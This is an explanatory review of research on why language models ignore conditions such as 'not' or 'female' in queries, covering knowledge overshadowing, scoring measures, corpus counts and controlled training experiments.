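# Systematic errors of language models on negated and gendered queries

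## What it means for a model to ignore part of a question

Large language models sometimes answer a question as if part of it were missing. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo, an open model, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its reply included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and often got the one answer the question rules out, in this case "Madrid".

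Either reply would be fine if the prompt left out one word, "female" in the first case and "not" in the second. Recent commercial models also answer as if "not" were absent. On questions they had answered correctly in plain form, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. The rates for all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%.

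### From a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the usual ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

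This loop has no step that compares the finished answer with the question. The word "female" can affect the answer only by making some names more likely and others less likely. Models that write out intermediate reasoning first can check a name against the request, but that check also consists of predicted tokens.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. A model with no further training continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it on examples of people carrying out instructions well, and often also by reinforcement learning that rewards responses people are predicted to prefer. Studies of ignored conditions use both kinds of model, and the same error means slightly different things in each. In *How Language Models Process Negation*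 (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), pretrained models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". That is a bad continuation, but nobody had trained those models to give correct answers, whereas a chat model that replies "Madrid" fails at what its extra training was for.

Both replies are hallucinations, in the broad sense of fluent output that is false or contradicts the prompt. Researchers disagree on how to subdivide the term. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates failures of factuality, measured against known facts, from failures of faithfulness, measured against the instruction, the context or logic. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, distinguishes output that conflicts with the training data from output that conflicts with the input, so an outdated answer that agrees with the training data does not count as a hallucination. A man on a list of women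 fits both categories in either scheme, because the implied claim about him is false and the list breaks the instruction. Isolating this failure requires examining the parts of the question.

### Conditions and overshadowing

A condition is a part of a query that restricts which answers are right. "Outstanding female AI scientists" has at least two conditions, "female" and "AI scientist". Zhang and colleagues built their requests from conditions such as gender, race, occupation, nationality and time, and treated negation as a special case. A condition like "female" narrows the set of right answers, so a model that ignores it may still name some women by chance. Negation instead replaces the set with everything outside it, so if "Madrid" is a right answer to a query without "not", it becomes wrong when "not" is added.

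Now take a prompt with two conditions, A and B, and let y be the model's output. In the 2024 definition, A overshadows B when

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

A model ignores condition B when the probabilities of the possible answers given both A and B are close to the probabilities given A alone. A is then the dominant condition and B the overshadowed one. In the first opening example, A is "AI scientist" and B is "female". In the second, A is "capital of Spain" and B is "not". If the model ignores several conditions at once, B can stand for all of them together.

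From here on, A is the dominant condition and B is the ignored one. The 2024 paper's table of examples has these letters the other way round.

The formula also fits harmless cases. "Which Spanish city is the capital of Spain?" has the same right answer without the word "Spanish", so a model should answer both versions the same way. Here, overshadowing therefore refers only to cases where removing the condition changes the right answer but hardly changes the model's answers.

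The definition also sets no threshold for "close", and users see an answer rather than a distribution. Suppose that "not" lowers the probability of "Madrid" from 95% to 60%. Greedy decoding still gives "Madrid", despite the large shift. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in six open models. Adding a negation shifted the preference between two candidate answers in the right direction for 95% to 98% of their paired prompts (prompts that differ only in the negation). But the models preferred the right candidate on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, which is about chance level. Saying that a model "ignored" a condition therefore describes its answer, and the condition may still have clearly affected the computation.

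### How true statements combine into a false one

Overshadowing can produce falsehoods from a corpus that contains none. Let B and D be two conditions that can stand beside A, B the frequent one and D the rare one. The corpus contains two true patterns:

- A and B give C.
- A and D give E.

If neither B nor D has much effect on the output, the model answers both queries as though it had seen only A. For the frequent query this does no harm, because C is what usually follows A anyway. For the rare query the model produces "A and D give C", a statement that appears nowhere in its training data. Zhang and colleagues call the result an amalgamated hallucination. (Their text prints the false statement as "A and D give E", which is the true one over again. Their own error measure, the probability of C given A and D, shows that this is a misprint.)

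A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Imagine m training statements of the frequent pattern and n of the rare one, and a model that takes no notice at all of D. Then

p(C | A, D) ≈ p(C | A) = m / (m + n)

At an imbalance ratio of 100:1, meaning 100 frequent statements for each rare one, the model gives the false answer about 99% of the time. Real models use D to some extent, so this is the extreme case.

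*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, describes the same structure in different notation, separating the tokens that two statements share from the tokens that distinguish them.

| Symbol | Role | Scientists | Spain | Symbol in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dominant condition | "AI scientist" | "capital of Spain" | X_share |
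| B | frequent companion of A | male | no negation | x_a |
| D | rare companion of A | "female" | "not" | x_b |
| C | right answer for A with B | Yann LeCun | Madrid | Y_a |
| E | right answer for A with D | Fei-Fei Li | another city, such as Paris | Y_b |

In the 2025 paper's opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer". The example involves neither gender nor negation. A model can ignore any condition in this way if the rest of the prompt points strongly enough to a different answer.

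### Three causes of the same wrong answer

A wrong answer alone does not show that the model ignored part of the question. The model may lack the necessary fact, or it may have the fact but ignore a condition in the question. The question may also be so odd or vague that the "wrong" answer reflects a reasonable reading of it.

Whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it affects how easily the error can be corrected. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models each question six times in a neutral form. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none were, and they set aside the rest. When they then changed the wording around the question, between 4% and 24% of the answers that had been reliably right turned wrong. Even a request to be factual and precise could cause an error.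 After such a request, Llama-3.1-8B named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, although it had previously given the correct answer, the polar bear. An extra instruction to be accurate despite any flaws in the text corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, depending on the model and setting, but less than 4% of errors where the fact was missing. Not every error despite knowledge comes from ignoring a condition, though, since these altered prompts did not restrict the right answer any further.

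Missing facts are also a weaker explanation for the strongest models' errors than they used to be. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. The reverse questions were especially hard. The request for women scientists is also reversed, because it goes from a description to a name, while a biography usually goes from a name to a description. A model could therefore have encoded every relevant fact and still name too few women, without specifically disregarding the word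 "female".

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) describe another test for such cases in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Because the first token itself carries some information, a corrected answer is only suggestive evidence that the model held the fact.

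A simpler check for negated questions is to ask the affirmative question first. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain has the fact it needs to rule Madrid out when the question is negated. Yoon and colleagues counted only such cases. They also found that the open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, the opposite of what we would expect if the errors came from ignorance. The check does not work for gendered questions, because a model that can list AI scientists may not know of any women among them. Testing for that knowledge requires separate questions about particular women and their fields.

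Once the model is known to have the relevant facts, deleting the condition tests whether it influenced the answer. For example, a researcher can ask for outstanding AI scientists with and without the word "female" and compare the answers. If the two lists are much the same, the word had little effect. A model that used the word but lacked the names would more likely change its answer in some other way, such as by inventing names, listing women from another profession or stating that it has none to offer. Zhang and colleagues automated the comparison in 2024 by removing one token of the prompt at a time and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed.

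Neither check deals with the third cause, a fault in the question. In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argued that researchers had been too quick to conclude that models disregard "not". They criticized tests that have a model complete "Birds cannot" and count "fly" as an error, because people do say that birds cannot fly, for example about ostriches or to quote a claim they are about to deny. They instead added a short context that leaves only one sensible reading. The model first completes "Jessica is a printer and she likes to". If its top choice is "draw", the test becomes "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to", and a second "draw" is plainly wrong. Models looked much better on tests of this kind. But *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) repeated the experiment with added controls, and several models that had seemed sensitive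 to negation, including BERT-large, failed them. So even when the context rules out other readings, a model may answer correctly without taking the "not" into account.

The same objection applies to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Hardly anyone would ask this outside a puzzle, and a chat model might reasonably take the "not" for a mistake. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and ambiguity, but they told the screening model not to judge naturalness. The link with confidence doesn't settle the matter either, because the negation looks more like a mistake when the plain answer is more obvious. However, the same models gave a different answer to many equally odd questions, and 87% to 98% of those new answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of a city. Oddness probably explains some of the repeated answers, but it seems unlikely to explain all of them.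 The objection has little force for the request for female AI scientists, because that is an ordinary request.

Rewording a vague question can help show whether a wrong answer is due to the question or the model. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a classifier to estimate that 16% to more than 50% of the questions in four common benchmarks can be interpreted in more than one way. They had a model reword those questions more precisely while keeping the expected answer the same. On one benchmark, HotpotQA, GPT-4o's score rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model could see the expected answers, so the gain is an upper bound, but errors that disappear after such a rewrite are due at least as much to the question as to the model. A direct answer from the model is poor evidence that the question was clear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing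 but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but answer the same question directly instead of asking what the user meant.

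## How the errors are classified and scored

After ruling out missing facts and unclear questions, researchers still have to decide how to group the errors and how to count them. Some group errors by the condition that the model ignores, others by cause, by the wording of the negation or by the format of the answer. Scores also differ in which questions they count, so the same hundred answers can yield an error rate of 45% or 50%.

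### Sorting by the ignored condition

The first paper on overshadowing sorted its examples by the condition the model ignored. Besides female AI scientists, Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo for male nurses, and its list included a woman. When asked for black scientists, the model named white and Asian ones, and when asked for famous homosexual marriages, it included Barack and Michelle Obama. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it replied that the user meant Albert Einstein.

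This grouping treats errors involving a social category and errors involving negation as the same failure. The nurse example is also evidence against the idea that such errors always favour men. But five prompts to one model show only that the failure occurs with several kinds of condition, not how often it occurs with each.

Some answers fit more than one group. In its list of female AI scientists, the model dropped the condition "female" for Yann LeCun and the condition "AI scientist" for Emine Saner, a journalist. Such a list has to be classified name by name.

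In their 2025 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues built a much larger collection called Overshadow, which they used to train models under controlled conditions. It has 11,800 synthetic samples made of random tokens and 1,980 samples for each of seven tasks in ordinary English. Most of the English tasks use invented facts, so that a model cannot have learned the answers in pretraining.

| Task | Frequent pattern | Rare pattern | Part ignored in an error |
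|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Who is a renowned physicist until 20?" Karen Thompson | The same question with "not": Jessica Hernandez | "not" |
| Gender | Several people's activities, all with one gender as the answer | Another person's activity, with a different gender | The description of the activity |
| Location | Several events, all in Dubai | Another event, in Istanbul | The description of the event |
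| Time | Several events, all in one future year | Another event, in a different year | The description of the event |
| Logic | A before B, B before C: A came first | A after B, B after C: C came first | "after" |
| Mathematics | 8 < 11 | 9.8 > 9.11 | The "9." in front of each number |
| Conflict | "Actions speak louder than" ends in "words" | The same proverb, with an instruction to end it in "thoughts" | The instruction |

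The prompt in the gender task describes what somebody did and asks for that person's gender. (The group assigned non-binary genders to some of the people.) The task's label is misleading because the model has to supply the gender, whereas a request for female scientists gives it as a condition. A model that fails the task has ignored the description of an activity. This failure is only indirect evidence of how the model treats the word "female".

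The collection also contains fewer separate test cases than its size suggests. For each of six imbalance ratios, from 2:1 to 100:1, the group made ten sets per task, each with one rare statement and between 2 and 100 frequent ones. Each task therefore has only ten rare statements at any given ratio. The group averaged its results over five runs, which evens out chance differences between runs but adds no new questions.

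### Causes, kinds of negation and kinds of task

General catalogues of hallucination include overshadowing but do not classify the conditions involved. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) lists types of hallucination separately from causes. Cossio puts overshadowing among the model-related causes, with overconfidence and random sampling, despite attributing it partly to imbalanced training data and having a separate group for data-related causes. Overshadowing was originally defined as a pattern in the model's output probabilities, so calling it a cause does not explain why the condition had so little effect.

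Cossio's list of types includes amalgamated hallucinations, defined as answers that wrongly combine several facts or conditions from one prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for a false blend of two true statements from the training data. Neither of Cossio's lists has an entry for negation or gender, so two people using this taxonomy could easily classify the same error, such as including a man in a list of women, under different types.

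Negation needs a finer classification of its own, because English has many ways to express it besides "not". Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, first separate negation by a logical operator from negation that is part of a word's meaning. They recognise three kinds of operator:

- Sentential negation uses words such as "no", "not" and "none".
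- Exclusion uses words such as "besides", or conflicting statements about "all" and "some".
- Affixal negation uses parts of words, such as "un-" and "-less".

Negation by meaning covers inherently negative words, such as "refuse" and "lack", and pairs of opposites, such as "north" and "south". "Male" and "female" would also fit the definition of such a pair, so this scheme could in principle include gendered queries.

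Much of the evidence on negation is narrow. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", "no" and "cannot", and left out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Yoon and colleagues used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". All of these are sentential negation or close to it, so the failure rates from both studies may not apply to "besides" or "without".

Even within that group, the words are not interchangeable. Yoon and colleagues discarded 17% of the 126,756 negated questions they generated, nearly always because the negation did not simply reverse the original question. "Never" accounted for 84% of those cases. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" adds a condition about time that is not in the original question.

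Petcu and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks cover the kinds of negation unevenly. They had GPT-4o mini translate the items of two search benchmarks, NevIR and ExcluIR, into logical formulas and sorted the items by type of negation. Of 225 validation items in NevIR, 79 used sentential negation, 54 used affixes and 44 used negative words such as "refuse", while 31 seemed to contain no negation. In ExcluIR, 2,820 of 3,452 items were exclusions, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can handle "not".

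The true share of exclusions in ExcluIR is probably even higher, because the method labels queries by their wording. One query asked about a gymnastics academy "while avoiding any mention" of a person's role. The method classified it as a negative word, although it is plainly an exclusion.

*Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) classifies errors by task. The paper covers negation blindness, in which a model answers a question correctly and then gives the same answer to its negation. The four tasks are answering yes or no, choosing from a list, filling a gap and replying freely. They differ in constrainedness, or how far the format limits the possible answers, and complexity, or how much the model has to consider. In one example, a model reads a passage about Jimi Hendrix and then has to say, in each of these formats, who did not set fire to his guitar at the Monterey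 Pop festival. Because the passage contains the answer to the question without the negation, these tasks test reading more than memory.

For the yes-or-no version, Kim and colleagues negated the name and asked "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", because people may well answer "yes" to both "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" Negating the name removes the ambiguity, but almost nobody writes this way, so some errors may come from the notation.

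In their main experiments, they mostly do not consider the kind of negation. In an additional test, they picked negating words at random from a list of 19, including "hardly", "rarely" and "seldom". One question was "Who hardly smokes the hookah in Alice in Wonderland?" Someone who seldom smokes still smokes, so repeating the original answer is less clearly a mistake with these words.

### Scores based on answers

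Zhang and colleagues score their training experiments with the relative hallucination rate. In the notation introduced earlier, C is the right answer to the frequent query (A with B) and a wrong answer to the rare query (A with D). The rate is

R = p(C | A, D) / p(C | A, B)

The score is the hallucination rate (how often the model wrongly answers the rare query with C) divided by the recall rate (how often it correctly answers the frequent query with C). Dividing by recall adjusts for frequent statements the model never learned, since it is unlikely to carry over an answer it doesn't know. A score of 0 means the model never gives C for the rare query, and a score of 1 means it gives C equally often for both queries. Other wrong answers don't count as hallucinations, so the score goes down if the model invents a third name for the rare query instead of giving C, even though that answer is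 also false.

Yoon and colleagues score each pair of questions in up to three steps. A judge model first checks whether the answer to the plain question is correct. If so, it checks whether the answer to the negated question means the same thing. The answer change rate is the share of correctly answered plain questions whose negated version gets an answer with a different meaning. Finally, the judge checks whether each changed answer is the kind the question asks for. For example, "Paris" in place of "Madrid" passes, while "bullfighting" would not. The category preservation rate is the share of changed answers that pass.

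Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 plain questions correctly and repeats 45 of those 90 answers when the questions are negated. The other 45 answers change, so its answer change rate is 45/90, or 50%. If 40 of the 45 changed answers are of the right kind, its category preservation rate is 40/45, or 89%. For the relative hallucination rate, R, the plain questions are the frequent queries and the negated ones are the rare queries. The hallucination rate is 0.45 and the recall rate is 0.90, so R is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

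The answer change rate and R add up to 1 here only because the example leaves out the ten questions that the model first got wrong. Suppose that, for five of those, the model answers the negated question with the right answer to the plain question. The hallucination rate then rises to 0.50 and R to 0.56. The answer change rate stays at 50% because it excludes those ten questions.

Kim and colleagues instead calculate their BLD score (for "blindness") by dividing the number of repeated correct answers by the total number of questions, which gives 45/100, or 45%.

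A changed answer can still be wrong. Suppose someone is both an actor and a singer. If a model gives "actor" as the person's occupation and then "singer" as an occupation the person does not have, the answer has changed and is of the right kind, but it is false. Yoon and colleagues guarded against this in one of their six sources by keeping only questions with exactly one answer. But they told the judge to disregard factual correctness when it assessed the kind of answer. The answer change rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of these questions that the model answers correctly under negation.

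The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the eight models under test and had screened the questions. Three authors checked its verdicts on 240 examples and agreed with 96% of them. All 240 came from another model, Gemma 3 12B, so the check would not have revealed whether Luna graded its own answers more leniently.

### Scores based on preferences and rankings

A "not" can affect a model's computation without changing its answer, so Zhou and colleagues also measured shifts in preference. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The test set has 162 questions in four wordings each, and every pair of prompts comes with two candidate answers, one correct for the plain prompt and the other for the negated prompt.

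Suppose the prompts are "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", with "bird" and "dog" as the candidates. If the logit of "bird" exceeds that of "dog" by 4 on the plain prompt and by 1 on the negated prompt, "bird" goes from about 55 times as probable as "dog" to 2.7 times as probable. This counts as a success for sensitivity, which measures only whether the preference moved in the right direction. Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which the right candidate has the higher logit, so the same pair counts as a failure there because "bird" is still ahead.

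A score based on answers would have counted this model as simply repeating itself. But a model can easily do well on sensitivity, because a drop from 4 to 3.9 counts as much as a drop from 4 to 1. A high value shows that negation usually has some effect in the right direction, but not how large the effect is. Negative accuracy compares only two candidates, so a model that prefers "dog" to "bird" might still rank some wrong third word above both.

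Search systems rank documents, so they need a different measure. Petcu and colleagues pair a question about which wavelengths of light chlorophyll absorbs with one about which it does not. One document covers the blue and red light that plants absorb, and the other covers the green light they reflect. Pairwise ranking accuracy counts the pair as correct only if the system puts the right document first for both questions. Random guessing gets each question right half the time and both right 25% of the time.

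A system that ignored "not" completely would rank the same document first for both questions, get one right and the other wrong, and score 0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score well below 25% is better evidence of ignored negation than a score of 25%. On a sample of the questions and documents that Petcu and colleagues generated, human annotators scored only about 66%, so some of a system's apparent errors may be due to unclear items.

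The table shows what each measure would give if the condition under test had no effect at all on the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Score if the condition has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relative hallucination rate | How often the frequent answer follows the rare query, divided by how often it follows the frequent query | 1 |
| Answer change rate | Changed answers, among questions first answered correctly | 0% |
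| Category preservation rate | Answers of the right kind, among changed answers | Undefined |
| BLD score | Repeated correct answers, among all questions | Same as accuracy on plain questions |
| Negative accuracy | Negated prompts on which the right candidate leads | 100% minus accuracy on plain prompts |
| Sensitivity | Paired prompts on which the preference moves the right way | 0% |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | Pairs of queries with both rankings right | 0% |

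The BLD score is unusual because its worst possible value depends on how well the model answers plain questions. A weak model has fewer correct answers to repeat and can look less blind for that reason alone. On the yes-or-no task, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a BLD score of 30.9% and Mistral-7B 31.7%, and concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo was least affected by negation blindness. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered only 76% of the plain questions correctly, against 91% for Mistral. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 41% of its correct answers and Mistral repeated 35%, which reverses their ranking.

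## Evidence from training data: corpus counts and controlled training

The leading explanation for why models ignore conditions in a query is that they follow the most frequent patterns in their training data. A model asked for female AI scientists, for example, would ignore "female" because its training text mostly pairs that occupation with men. Researchers have tested this explanation by searching a model's training corpus for the patterns behind its errors, and by training models on small datasets with frequencies they controlled.

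### Counting mentions in OLMo's corpus

Most developers keep their training data private, but anyone can search Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train OLMo-7B. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the group or pattern in each of the five OLMo requests described earlier appears in Dolma, and how often its more common counterpart does.

| Request | Answers that ignore the condition | Other answers | Mentions in Dolma | Ratio |
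|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding female AI scientists | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li; Emine Saner (a journalist) | 431 to 0 | Undefined |
| Outstanding male nurses | Danielle Haddad | Drew Elliott, Michael Pettigrew, John Holland; Stephen Reisinger (soccer) | 112,177 to 5,124 | 22:1 |
| Outstanding black scientists | George Smith, Daniel Chee Tsui, Linton Wells II | Dorothy J. Hart (an actress) | 120,650 to 15,204 | 8:1 |
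| Famous homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | Ellen DeGeneres and Portia de Rossi; "Neil Patrick Gaskarth" and David Burtka | 15,446 to 4,045 | 4:1 |
| Who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity | Albert Einstein | None | 11,365 to 7,265 | 1.6:1 |

All five errors favour the more common counterpart, as expected. But each request has only one answer, so there is no error rate to compare with the counts. A proper test would need many requests with different ratios, including some where the stated condition is the common one. Even in this small set, the errors do not grow with the ratio. The list of nurses has the largest defined ratio but only one woman among five names, while three of the four "black scientists" are white or Asian at a ratio of 8:1.

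The lists also suggest that OLMo made some use of the conditions. If it had ignored "male" and followed the corpus counts, about 96% of the nurses it named would have been women, but four out of five were men. The counts for AI scientists were 431 to 0 in favor of men, so a model that ignored "female" should have named no women, but half of those OLMo named were women (counting the journalist). Zhang and colleagues did not report OLMo's answers to the same requests without the condition, so the probe does not show that any of the five cases meets their definition of overshadowing.

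The counts are hard to interpret. The zero for female AI scientists presumably comes from a search for a narrow set of phrases, since OLMo could hardly have learned who Fei-Fei Li is from a corpus that never mentions one. Such a search misses most of the relevant text, because writers seldom point out that a male scientist is male. For the nurses, it is also unclear which count belongs to which gender. The 2024 table labels that row "male>female", which would make men the frequent group and the woman on the list a counterexample to the theory. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues changed the label to "female>male", which is more plausible, but they kept the same numbers and didn't explain the change.

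The negated question is the weakest of the five. Almost anyone would be a correct answer to a question about who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity, so OLMo may well have taken it for a clumsy description of Einstein. The question also has by far the smallest imbalance, with 1.6 affirmative mentions for each negated one. That is too small to explain why a model would ignore "not", because imbalances at least that large are common and models don't usually ignore the rarer wording.

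### Single answers from other models

An appendix to the 2024 paper has similar examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Asked for an outstanding female AI scientist, the model answered, "While not female, Yoshua Bengio has significantly contributed" to the field. The word "female" clearly affected the reply, but not the choice of name.

In another example, GPT-3.5 listed ten authors as Nobel Prize nominees who never won. None of the ten won, but the list includes Emily Dickinson, who died in 1886, fifteen years before the first prizes. The output met the negated condition (not winning) but failed the affirmative one (being nominated), so models don't always fail on the negated part of a query.

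The 2025 paper adds one or two questions for each of three newer models. These models' training corpora are private, so Zhang and colleagues could not count occurrences in them and instead inferred the dominant condition from the models' wrong answers.

- GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the box is opened. When a longer prompt listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and something radioactive, the answer rose to 50%, as in the famous thought experiment with a living cat.
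- DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, as an author of *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. Its answer also included Yi Tay, who did write it.
- Qwen-Chat offered Yoshua Bengio as a very famous African researcher in machine learning.

Only the cat example compares two prompts. The group attributed the change to length, since "dead" makes up a smaller part of the longer prompt. But the longer prompt also looks more like the usual telling of the thought experiment, and that may matter more than length. All three examples are reasonable illustrations of the idea, but they are weak evidence for a cause because explaining the errors by frequency requires frequency data.

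### Training on invented facts

To control the frequencies, Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented facts. The 2024 experiments had four steps:

1. The group took statements from CounterFact, a collection of false statements, and turned them into questions and answers. For example, "Jan Peerce performed jazz music at festivals" became "Where did Jan Peerce perform?" with the answer "festivals".
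2. They built training sets with 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples of a frequent pattern for each example of a rare one.
3. They fine-tuned five pretrained models on these sets, which means that they continued the training of finished models on the new data. Each model went through its data 40 times.
4. They asked both kinds of question again and calculated the relative hallucination rate, R.

The training data included the rare example, so each model had been trained on the right answer 40 times before the test. The table gives R in percent for the two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, at the lowest and highest ratios.

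| Task | Llama, 10:1 | Llama, 100:1 | Mistral, 10:1 | Mistral, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7 | 70.5 | 36.6 | 59.4 |
| Location of an event | 51.2 | 74.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| Gender | 57.8 | 68.2 | 50.6 | 75.3 |
| Negation | 72.7 | 83.0 | 73.6 | 88.3 |

The error rate rose with the imbalance ratio on every task. This is much better evidence than the corpus counts, because the group set the ratio in advance and used the same model throughout. It shows that imbalance can cause a model to give a frequent answer to a rare question, even when all the training examples are consistent with each other.

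The controlled training does not show that imbalance accounts for most of the errors. On the negation task, Llama scored 72.7% at 10:1, and ten times as many frequent examples added only about 10 percentage points. A training set with equal numbers of both patterns would show how often the model mixes them up for other reasons. Neither paper included one; the lowest ratio was 10:1 in the 2024 paper and 2:1 in the 2025 paper.

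The invented facts could be one such reason. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) links training on new facts to greater reliance on the surrounding context and a higher risk of hallucination. Adding a small amount of familiar knowledge late in training restored the model's attention to the key entities and substantially reduced the errors. A model that relies on the context instead of the one detail that matters would do badly on all of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. This could have raised R at every ratio, but it would not explain why R increased with the ratio.

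### What the gender and negation tasks measure

Zhang and colleagues' third task, which they call "gender bias", has little to do with social stereotypes. The published version of the 2025 paper includes a set of training examples for the location task, which works the same way. Five unrelated events have the answer "Dubai", including one in which a composer accepts a job and moves to Paris. The sixth event, in which a toy company moves its headquarters from Paris to London, has the answer "Istanbul".

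None of these descriptions indicates the correct answer, and some suggest a different one. A model can get "Istanbul" right only by memorising it together with the sixth event. Otherwise, its best guess is "Dubai", the answer to five of the six questions.

In the gender task, the group likewise paired activities with genders and chose how common each gender was. A high rate therefore means the model falls back on whichever gender was more common in the training set, as it would if the labels were colours. To measure stereotype bias, the researchers would need a training set in which the genders are equally common, so that they could check whether the model makes more mistakes about, say, a male nurse than a female one.

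The figures of 57.8% to 68.2% for Llama and 50.6% to 75.3% for Mistral are evidence about label imbalance. They may still help explain errors about real people, because real text is also imbalanced.

The negation task more closely resembles the errors it is meant to explain. Its two questions about a renowned physicist differ only in the word "not", so a model that gives the same name for both behaves as if the word were absent.

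However, a model can solve this task without understanding negation. It only has to learn that one extra word goes with a different name, so a nonsense word in place of "not" would pose the same problem. The models had presumably learned a good deal about "not" in pretraining, which should have made the task easier, yet they did worse on negation than on any other task. This may be because the two questions differ by only one word in about nine, whereas in the location task they differ by a whole sentence describing the event.

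### Results with random tokens

The group then built the conditions and answers from random sequences of tokens, so that neither stereotypes nor knowledge of the world could affect the results. In the 2024 version of this experiment, R rose from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100.0% at 100:1 for Llama-2-7B, and from 74.3% to 100.0% for Mistral-7B. At 100%, the distinguishing tokens had no effect on how often the frequent answer appeared.

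Smaller models reached similar levels. In Pythia, a family of models that share one design and differ mainly in size, the smallest version tested (160 million parameters) rose from 46.6% to 95.8%.

The group also varied the length ratio of the shared part of the prompt to the part that distinguishes the two patterns, from 1:1 to 100:1. The rate rose as the shared part got longer. It rose less for larger models because their rate was already high when the shared part was short.

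These results show that a model can confuse a rare pattern with a frequent one even when both consist of meaningless tokens, so it can ignore a condition even when no social association is involved. When a real model includes a man in a list of women, a stereotype may well contribute, but the wrong name alone does not prove that one did.

### The log-linear law

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues summarised the effects of imbalance, length and model size in three equations:

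R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the imbalance ratio and S is the number of model parameters. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. The group counts seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", and the distinguishing part, "singer", is one of them, so L is 7. The other symbols are constants the group fitted to its data. P_c is the ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero, and α determines how steeply the line rises.

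Because the equations use logarithms, multiplying P by ten always adds the same number of percentage points to R. In the 2024 negation figures for Llama-2-7B, R was 72.7% at 10:1 and 83.0% at 100:1, a gain of 10.3 points. A straight line between those two points on a logarithmic scale predicts 76.8% at 25:1 and 79.9% at 50:1. The measured rates were 76.8% and 81.5%, so the line fits well. For Mistral on the gender task, the same method predicts 60.4% and 67.9%, while the measured rates were 55.1% and 64.4%, a looser fit with a similar trend.

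The law can only hold over a limited range. Llama's synthetic rate had already reached 100% at 100:1, so another tenfold increase could not add the same amount again. Extending the line for negation to a ratio of 1:1, where neither pattern is more common, gives 62%. That is too far outside the data to be reliable, but it illustrates why the missing balanced training set matters.

To test the law, the group fitted it to models trained on random tokens and compared its predictions with the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary English. The average relative prediction error was 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, that would mean predicting 46% or 54%. The group presents the law as a way to estimate hallucination rates before training a model.

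The test covers less than this suggests. For each task, the group varied only one of the three factors:

| Factor varied | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Location, negation, mathematics | Various |
| Imbalance ratio | Time, conflict, logic | Llama-7B |
| Relative length | Several tasks combined | GPT-J-6B and Pythia-410M |

Gender is not a separate task, and negation appears only in connection with model size. The 8.0% figure therefore gives no specific information about how gender errors depend on any of the factors, or how negation errors depend on imbalance.

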